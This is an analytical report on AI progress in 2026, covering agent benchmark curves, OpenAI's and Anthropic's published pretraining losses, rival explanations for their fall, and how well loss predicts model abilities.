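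An agent could test its own work any number of times. It could also submit work to a separate grader, which held hidden tests and returned feedback. The model's parameters did not change during a run, so an agent could improve only by using feedback, files and earlier attempts. These are the average best scores so far, out of 100.

| Agent | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
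| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

ByteDance's team fitted these averages with the curve that Khatri and colleagues used, replacing compute with time and setting the starting score to zero. To explain the shape, the team treats a task as a network of partial results, in which each result makes others easier to reach. If x is the share of the attainable score achieved so far, then

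dx/d(ln t) = βx(1 − x).

Progress starts slowly because the agent has few results to build on, and it slows again at the end because few are left to find. Solving the equation gives the S-shaped curve. The derivation assumes that the tasks have few bottlenecks and that the amount left to explore grows in proportion at each level of difficulty.

The fits explain at least 99.7% of the variation for every agent, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a best-so-far score can only rise and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the jumps in individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for this one. A straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717. The evidence for levelling off is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Not every agent levelled off within 12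 hours, however. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4 and only 4.1 between hours 4 and 8, while GLM-5.1 gained 4.4 points in the first period and 4.5 in the second.

The S-shape also comes partly from the way benchmarks are scored. Earlier studies found that benchmark scores follow the same kind of curve as pretraining grows, even though the loss follows a power law.

The team tested whether an agent's best score rises with more time only because it has more chances to get lucky. They gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run reached an average of 43.0, while the best of the six attempts reached 36.1, so the agent was building on its earlier work, at least on these tasks.

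Newer agents also improved faster within a run. The team chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored similarly, about 7 points on average, and measured the gain over two hours. That gain rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A fit to the leading models gives a doubling time of about three months. The trend covers few tasks and about seven months. It also starts near the bottom of the S-curve, where a moderately faster agent can multiply its two-hour gain. As scores approach the ceiling, the doubling has to slow even if agents keep getting faster at the same rate.

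## The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 and its rival explanations

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved while its reasoning models were setting benchmark records, then dropped sharply in 2026. On 22 November, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of its base models (the pretrained models before any reinforcement learning). OpenAI measured it on a held-out sample of its own code. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) and 机器之心 report the values.

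| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) describes the models in between. GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 was roughly level with GPT-4.5. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 40% to 47%, with nearly all the gain coming in 2026.

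### METR's two lines

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had published. In their fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out the unreleased model because OpenAI had plotted it by evaluation date rather than release date. Including it would have made the recent line steeper.

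The speed-up of 7.1 times is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's estimate as roughly 4 to 10 times. At least seven of the 13 models came out before the break, so the second slope depends on at most six, all released within about nine months. Some of the points probably represent the same pretrained model. For example, GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, which would be expected if OpenAI built both on the same base model.

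The choice of baseline matters too. The loss fell by 0.073 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which took about a year if GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as in Epoch AI's data. It then fell by only 0.011 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. METR's first line falls by 0.022 a year, which is an average of the steep drop and the nearly flat stretch and doesn't describe either well.

Comparing only the models that set a new record for lowest loss gives a smaller speed-up. The loss fell by 0.019 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about 3.4 times as fast. This calculation is cruder than METR's because it uses only two endpoints for each period, but it shows how much of the sevenfold figure comes from o3 and other models whose loss was higher than GPT-4.5's.

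### Could it be a measurement error?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worried that the shape of the chart was an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The o200k vocabulary is about twice as large, so it splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the total loss on the text stays the same.

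If the switch reduced the number of tokens in OpenAI's code sample by 5%, GPT-4's loss would be 0.961 in the new units, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.057 instead of 0.009. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, part of the flat stretch comes from the change in units, and METR's ratio is too high. But a change in 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026. To explain even the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, another new tokenizer would have to split the same code into about 15% more tokens, whereas OpenAI's earlier switch reduced the number of tokens.

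OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Random error is probably not a serious problem, because every model is tested on the same text and chance is unlikely to make the loss fall in several successive models. A bigger worry is that the sample is one company's code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous things developers still have to get right. Raising that share would probably lower the loss on this test more than the loss on novels or news. If the sample contains code that OpenAI's own models generated, later models trained on similar code might also predict it unusually well. Either effect would exaggerate how much the models had improved at predicting text in general.

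According to 机器之心, Kaplan criticizes loss as a basis for limits, arguing that a developer can make the loss look worse, with almost no harm to the finished product, by changing the final decay of the learning rate or adding other training objectives. The same choices could also unintentionally shift the loss from one generation to the next.

Release dates add a smaller distortion. If OpenAI had cut the delay between training and release by six months during the nine months after the break, those nine months of releases would cover fifteen months of progress. That would steepen the line by a factor of 1.7, well short of 7.

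### How much improvement the fall represents

The chart plots loss against time, so the steeper line doesn't show that the scaling exponent has changed. If the exponent stayed constant, converting the loss into effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) shows how much faster compute or efficiency would have to grow to produce the steeper line.

OpenAI has not published a scaling law for this code, so the constants have to come from elsewhere. The first row below uses an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, as in the 2020 law. The other two rows use the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.18 and a guess at the irreducible loss, which must be below 0.732 for this code.

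| Assumed law | Yearly growth before the break | Yearly growth after the break | Average, GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, exponent 0.05 | 1.6× | 45× | 2.7× |
| Floor 0.50, exponent 0.18 | 1.4× | 15× | 2.0× |
| Floor 0.65, exponent 0.18 | 1.6× | 160× | 3.7× |

These figures are rough, since an exponent fitted to web text may be wrong for code. Still, the first column is as odd as the second. The efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023 average about 2.1 times a year before counting any growth in compute, so an industry that was also buying more processors every year should have done much better than 1.6. The average over the whole period looks ordinary. An explanation of the drop in 2026 should also explain why progress was so slow before it.

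### More compute and better methods

自由時報 reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's progress in 2026 mainly to long-running research and investment in compute. As chief scientist, he can see the training records, so his account is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But it doesn't separate the contributions of the two, which have different implications.

Compute alone does not explain the steeper fall well. Under a fixed scaling law, a line 7.1 times as steep requires the yearly growth factor of training compute to be raised to the power of 7.1. A company that had been doubling its compute each year would have to multiply it by about 137 each year instead. A large one-off increase is more plausible, especially as a campus of about one gigawatt in Abilene, Texas, was due to be ready for OpenAI in 2026. If OpenAI moved from a cheap model to a much larger one, the loss would drop once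 and then go back to falling at the rate its compute budget allowed.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would directly test whether more compute explains the fall in loss. It does if the 2026 models lie on the same line as the earlier ones. If they lie below it, OpenAI must also have improved its methods or its data.

Some indirect evidence supports better methods as the explanation. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth over the past few years. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run. Anthropic's experience shows that a company can lower its loss substantially without enormous training runs, though OpenAI may have done so differently.

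Even with the compute figures, the two causes would be hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If a company adopted such a design and increased its compute at the same time, an analyst could credit part of the gain to either cause. Comparing OpenAI's old and new recipes at several scales would settle the matter, but the company has not published such a comparison.

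### Help from AI

OpenAI's models now do some of the research for their successors. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) describes an internal study that OpenAI released on 18 November. On tasks expected to take a human researcher two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. One researcher who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra said the key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change.

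This is good evidence that AI contributed to the latest model, but that contribution came too late to have started the fall. METR's break is in February 2026, and the research behind a model released around then took place mostly in 2025. In March 2026 the agents were still failing more than three-quarters of these tasks. Pachocki also credits automation with only a smaller part of the year's progress.

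The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI assistance, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments. These estimates don't carry over to OpenAI's loss, but both are consistent with AI having contributed little to the start of the fall and a good deal to its later stages.

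### A catch-up after slow years

OpenAI may have neglected pretraining for a while and then returned to it. Don't Worry About the Vase takes the chart to show that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Raschka likewise says that pretraining was boring and most attention went to reinforcement learning.

If so, the flat stretch partly reflects product decisions. OpenAI had a model with a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, yet o3, released two months later, had a higher loss of 0.902. A smaller base model is cheaper to run, and reinforcement learning was bringing large gains on top of it. Meanwhile, researchers inside and outside the company would have kept finding better designs and data, and new processors would have arrived. The result would have been an overhang of unused methods and compute, and a company that finally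 applied it would see several years of improvement in a few models.

The overhang explanation accounts for both halves of the chart, which the others don't do without extra assumptions, and it fits the ordinary average in the table above. It is the natural default until there is evidence against it. It overlaps with the explanations from compute and methods, since an overhang consists of both, but it adds that the recent pace is temporary.

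Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the overhang, which is the hypothesis's weak point. The company has not said which improvements it had ready in 2024 and 2025, or why it waited. The unreleased model is also awkward for the hypothesis because its loss is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. If OpenAI is working through a backlog, it had not finished by November.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published the same kind of chart for Anthropic. 机器之心 gives the values.

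| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

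Faisal reports that the two companies' data and units differ, so a loss of 0.237 doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is three times better than GPT-6.2 Astra at predicting text. A token is often three or four characters long, so dividing by characters instead of tokens would by itself shrink a loss by that factor. Even with the units converted, the losses would not be comparable, because some text is more predictable than other text and the lowest achievable loss differs between the two samples.

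The shapes of the curves are easier to compare, since a ratio of two slopes on the same chart doesn't depend on the units. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026, about twice as fast. Even that ratio may be too high, because the chart plots the internal models before any release and the earlier models at their release dates. With released models only, the recent rate is about 0.031 a year and the ratio about 1.5.

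机器之心 is right that Anthropic's curve became steeper in 2026, but the change is much smaller than OpenAI's. Because Anthropic's curve steepened on different data, OpenAI's fall is less likely to be purely an artefact of its test. The difference in size fits a backlog better than it fits improved research agents or published discoveries, which were available to both companies and would probably have sped both up by roughly similar amounts. A backlog would be specific to each company, and Anthropic had less catching up to do: its loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026, while OpenAI mostly released models near 0.90. With only two companies to compare, this evidence is only suggestive.

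### What the next models should look like

The explanations make different predictions. The table starts from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and looks a year ahead.

| Main cause of the fall | What happens next | Loss of the newest released model, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A backlog, now used up | The loss returns to its average pace since GPT-4, 0.041 a year | about 0.72 |
| Faster growth in compute, or a steady stream of better methods | The loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year | about 0.605 |
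| Increasing help from AI | The loss falls faster and faster | below 0.605 |
| A test that favours recent models | The loss on other kinds of text falls much less than the loss on OpenAI's code | no particular value |

The date when OpenAI releases a model as good as its internal one will be an early test. On METR's steeper line, a released model should reach 0.732 in January 2027, about two months after GPT-6.2 Astra. At the average pace since GPT-4, it would take until about July.

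Release dates may become a worse guide to research progress, however. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If OpenAI held a model back for similar reasons, its chart would flatten even though its researchers were progressing as fast as before. Plotting each model by the date its pretraining ended would avoid this.

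A slowdown would not prove the catch-up hypothesis either, because the decline has to slow under every explanation. At 0.156 a year, the loss would reach zero in less than five years, which is impossible because some of the loss is irreducible. A return to the old pace within a year would favour a backlog, while a gradual flattening over several years could be ordinary diminishing returns.

Pachocki wrote that a rush of basic advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as early as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 虎嗅网 recounts that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before solutions suddenly began to arrive one after another. Pachocki thinks research on training algorithms could go the same way once models are good enough to take a real part in it.

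The word "conceivably" matters because this is an argument from analogy, and the two fields differ in how quickly researchers can check an idea. A computer can verify a formal proof without training a new model, but a new pretraining method has to be tested in training runs. Even then, a method that beats its rivals at small scale can fall behind them at large scale, as the crossing curves of rival designs and filtered datasets show. Models might therefore produce good ideas much faster than OpenAI could test them. The agents' success rate doubled between March and October, which is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but it was measured on tasks of a few hours, and a fundamental advance in pretraining usually takes much longer.

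## What a lower loss does and does not predict about abilities

A developer can forecast that its next model will have a loss of 0.70 and still not know whether that model can break into a company's network. The loss is an average over every token in a body of text, but success at a task can depend on very few tokens, or on getting many consecutive steps right.

### Averages and long tasks

Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, indentation and repeated variable names, are easy to predict from what came before, and even weak models get them right. Whether the program works may depend on a handful of others, such as the choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to" in a loop. Suppose one token in a thousand is decisive, and a new model raises the probability of the right choice from 50% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 0.59 nats, but the average loss falls by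 only 0.0006, about a fifth of the run-to-run variation that Saunders and colleagues measured. A model can also get better at predicting licence notices and comment styles, which lowers the average loss without making its programs more likely to run.

Long tasks magnify small differences in the success rate of each step. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

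| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from about 0.6% to about 37%. A tester who graded only finished tasks would conclude that the old model can't do the work and the new one often can, although grading each step would show a gain of four percentage points.

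When each step is the choice of one token, the probability of success can be calculated exactly from the loss. The loss on a token is ℓ = −ln p, so the probability of getting all n steps right is p^n = e^(−nℓ), which depends exponentially on the loss. In the example, the loss on the decisive tokens falls from 0.051 to 0.010.

The steps of a real task affect one another. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may fail at everything afterwards, while one that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. A model that errs on 5% of steps but catches and fixes four out of five errors ends up right on 99% of steps. Developers teach this checking largely through reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why o3 is so much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

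### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers could predict a model's loss well but not its particular abilities. One of their examples was three-digit addition by the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

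Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the answers. For example, a sum with a five-digit answer might be graded as correct only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden takeoff. The average number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. When Schaeffer and colleagues regraded GPT-3's arithmetic in this gentler way, the jump became a steady improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. In image networks, where nobody had reported emergence, they produced it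 by choosing a harsh enough metric.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes at points in training where their losses were equal, and found that they scored about the same. This is good evidence that loss tracks ability better than size does, at least among models that share a design and training data. On some tasks, however, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. The threshold remained even with continuous metrics, so harsh grading doesn't explain every sudden improvement.

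Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict from pretraining loss, as Schaeffer and colleagues discussed in a later paper. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 30% will choose it if no other option exceeds 25%, but not if another option has 40%, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

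The 2023 critics were right that a jump in an all-or-nothing score isn't evidence of a jump inside the model. But a smooth measure helps forecasters predict an ability only if they have already chosen the measure and know the level at which the ability starts to matter. A smooth total loss also doesn't show that abilities arrive gradually. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, a network learns skills one at a time, and the loss curve looks smooth because there are so many of them.

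### Forecasting benchmark scores

Forecasting a model's score on a known test is easier than forecasting a new ability. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its performance on a set of programming problems. According to the model's technical report, the company assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, and fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was close to GPT-4's actual result.

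Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple extended this kind of law to other benchmarks in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed,

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α,

where C is training compute and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. If a tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, a model that scores 50% is followed by models that score 71% and 84%. The method skips the loss altogether, so errors in predicting the loss can't carry over into the score.

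Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho were more sceptical the same year in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different validation set, could change the trend completely. These results are compatible with Krajewski's, because a developer who controls the training recipe and picks benchmarks with smooth trends can forecast scores on them, but the same method may not work on other benchmarks.

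In May 2026, Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* presented a cheaper method called Item Response Scaling Laws. Sang Truong is its first author, and Koyejo and Schaeffer, two of the critics from 2023, also worked on it. The method borrows from exams such as the SAT and uses the same branch of statistics as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each question has an estimated difficulty, and a model that answers correctly gets harder questions next. This works because most questions reveal little about any given model. In the simplest version of the statistics, a question is informative in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly is therefore about 13 times as informative as one it has a 98% chance of answering correctly.

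According to Stanford HAI, about 50 well-chosen questions can match the accuracy of conventional evaluations that use 10,000 or more. Without this reduction, a full scaling study could require 10 trillion queries, because it puts every question to many models and samples each answer repeatedly. The saving will matter most to academics, who can rarely afford such studies. But the method still needs a bank of questions with known difficulties, and nobody can write one for an ability that nobody has yet thought to test.

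### Pachocki's ladder

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes inferring a model's abilities directly from its loss. He believes that tracking progress in training better compressors is "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), he prefers perplexity to benchmarks because models quickly reach the top of any particular benchmark, whereas perplexity has been the same measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. The article lists the perplexity levels he describes, all measured on OpenAI's own code.

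| Log-perplexity | Model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation, and the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| below 0.8 | recent models | large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a newer model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | none yet | further transformative abilities, not specified |

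The last row is the only forecast, and its date could be close. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. An internal model would reach 0.70 around February 2027 at the steeper rate that Cotra and Denain fitted to the 2026 models, or around September at OpenAI's average rate since GPT-4.

Reaching the window means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token rises from 47% to about 50%. This gain compounds over many tokens, so a drop of 0.07 nats per token, from 0.76 to 0.69, makes the correct version of a 100-token passage about 1,100 times as probable. But 0.70 has no special mathematical significance, and Pachocki doesn't claim to know which abilities will appear there. He adds that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

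Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, pointed to this gap in a post that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces. He wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would fall where on the chart. That claim is too broad to check, and forecasts such as OpenAI's for GPT-4 show that some abilities were predictable in a narrower sense. But those forecasts extrapolated scores on an existing test and didn't identify in advance the loss at which models would start solving open problems. Yudkowsky's objection seems correct on that point, and Pachocki's own uncertainty about the next window supports it.

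The ladder's record is also weaker than the table suggests. Pachocki matched the first four levels to abilities after seeing what the models could do, and many different explanations would fit four points chosen in hindsight. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, so a single level covers nearly three years of rapid progress. According to KIberblick, Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning raises abilities dramatically without lowering perplexity.

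Because the irreducible loss is unknown, the size of a drop in loss is hard to interpret. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.65, the same drop removes 64%. When loss is close to the irreducible level, a small drop could represent a very large improvement in what the model has learned.

### Turning loss into a forecast from first principles

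The Direct Approach, an older proposal by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, relates abilities to losses without relying on hindsight. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Yuxi Liu, 2024) explains it in terms of how long a model could pass for a human writer. A perfect judge reading human text gains evidence that a person, not the model, wrote it. The average gain per token, in nats, equals the model's reducible loss, L − E. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3, nats. With Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.157, that takes about 15 tokens. With a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the reducible loss is 0.046 and it takes about 50 tokens.

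The model would need a reducible loss of 0.00023 to remain convincing for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper. Reaching that loss would take about 8 × 10^15 times Chinchilla's compute under the refitted Chinchilla law. Liu, using different assumptions, estimated that a GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

Less than three years later, in October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model. The derivation is still sound. A model that no judge can tell from a scientist can do what scientists write about, so the calculation gives a sufficient condition for the ability. The condition isn't necessary, because a judge can recognise a model by its phrasing even when its proofs are correct. Reinforcement learning further widens the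 gap between ability and resemblance to human writing by rewarding correct answers regardless of how human they look.

### Neighbouring models in a security test

An ability can appear abruptly between releases. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start, so it doesn't show how they would perform against a company with active defenders.

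Breaking into a network is a long task with an all-or-nothing result. If it took 100 independent steps, a model that succeeded at each step 95.5% of the time would complete about one attempt in a hundred, while a model that succeeded 99.9% of the time would complete about nine in ten. The institute's result is therefore compatible with steady improvement in the underlying skills. Anyone who judged the danger by the previous model's score would still have underestimated it.

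OpenAI's loss fell a good deal, from roughly 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with advances in security. This fits his ladder, but OpenAI may also have changed its reinforcement learning between these models, and the test can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of lower loss. A forecaster who knew both losses in advance would have had reason to expect the newer model to be better at hacking, but couldn't have predicted that it would break into this particular network.

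### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

A lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct answers. Loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, works out the consequences. In its simplest case, a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence q, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its log-perplexity is

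−a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q).

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.50. One that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.69, almost the same as a coin toss, because log-perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Anyone choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model.

The DeepMind team also proves a stronger result about copying strings of zeros and ones. Suppose a transformer of a common type can confidently copy every prefix of some infinite string. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity is close to that on the prefix it copies correctly. If the model is completely certain on the first string, its log-perplexity on the strings it copies wrongly tends to zero as their length grows.

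This happens because changing one symbol in a very long input barely changes the output of such a network. A model that reliably copies a long row of zeros will also write all zeros when the last digit is a one. That single mistake adds little to the average loss. Suppose the string has 1,000 digits, and the model gives each of the first 999 correct digits a probability of 99.99% and the last one 0.1%. Its loss is 0.007. A model that gives every correct digit 99% copies the whole string perfectly but has a higher loss, 0.010.

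In tests on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance of copying the altered string correctly collapsed as the string got longer, while the losses on the two strings converged. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

The proof shows that a model can have a very low loss and still be wrong. It has less bearing on whether loss is a good guide to overall progress, because it doesn't show that such failures are common. In the team's experiments on another simple task, choosing a model by perplexity gave the wrong choice mainly when the test data differed from the training data. That is a more practical worry for OpenAI's chart, which covers only code.

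Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma to avoid assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to the rest. It measures how well a model predicts text from 546 domains, including individual Reddit forums and programming languages.

### How fast abilities grow at a fixed loss

The best estimate of how much the loss misses comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted in November 2026, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying base model on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

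ECI = constant + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date).

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with equal base-model loss, came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov divides the first rate by the second and concludes that abilities at a fixed loss improve 52% as fast as the frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

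This result is close to what Don't Worry About the Vase guessed, which was that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". But the regression has only 19 data points, and later models tend to have lower losses, so it has limited power to separate the effect of the date from the effect of the loss. The share also depends on the denominator, and the same 6.9 points would be 42% of the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier including closed models.

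All 19 were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the one-off gain from adding reasoning. That gain was large, since a rate of 6.9 points a year would account for only about 6 of the 18 points between GPT-4o and o3. If developers find another method as powerful as reasoning, abilities at a fixed loss could again rise much faster than this trend suggests.

The index's arbitrary units add to the uncertainty. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to IQ points. A 52% share of the index's points isn't necessarily a 52% share of anything a user would notice.

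Ivanov's data are more reassuring about the choice of test text. Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's chart may make recent models look better than they are because developers now train them on more code. Among the open-weight models, losses on mixtures of code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and the headline figure hardly depended on which mixture Ivanov used. But losses on individual datasets sometimes correlated less strongly, and OpenAI's sample comes from a single source.

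Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Open-weight developers may be able to improve their later training partly by imitating stronger models, a shortcut unavailable to whoever is ahead. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic can spend far more on reinforcement learning. The 52% figure could be too high or too low for their models, and they have published losses for too few of them to repeat the calculation.

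## Whether AI-assisted research is bending the trend at Anthropic

Anthropic's models have improved roughly twice as fast since late 2025 as they did before, and forecasters disagree about why. If the company made one large advance, the trend should return to its old slope once the gains from that advance run out. If Claude is speeding up the research that produces the next Claude, the trend could stay steep or keep getting steeper.

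### How faster research could feed on itself

Better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which make better AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the disagreement about where this leads. Some experts expect the loop to produce several years' worth of progress in one year. Others expect it to be blocked because new algorithms get harder to find or because testing them takes computing power that can't grow as quickly.

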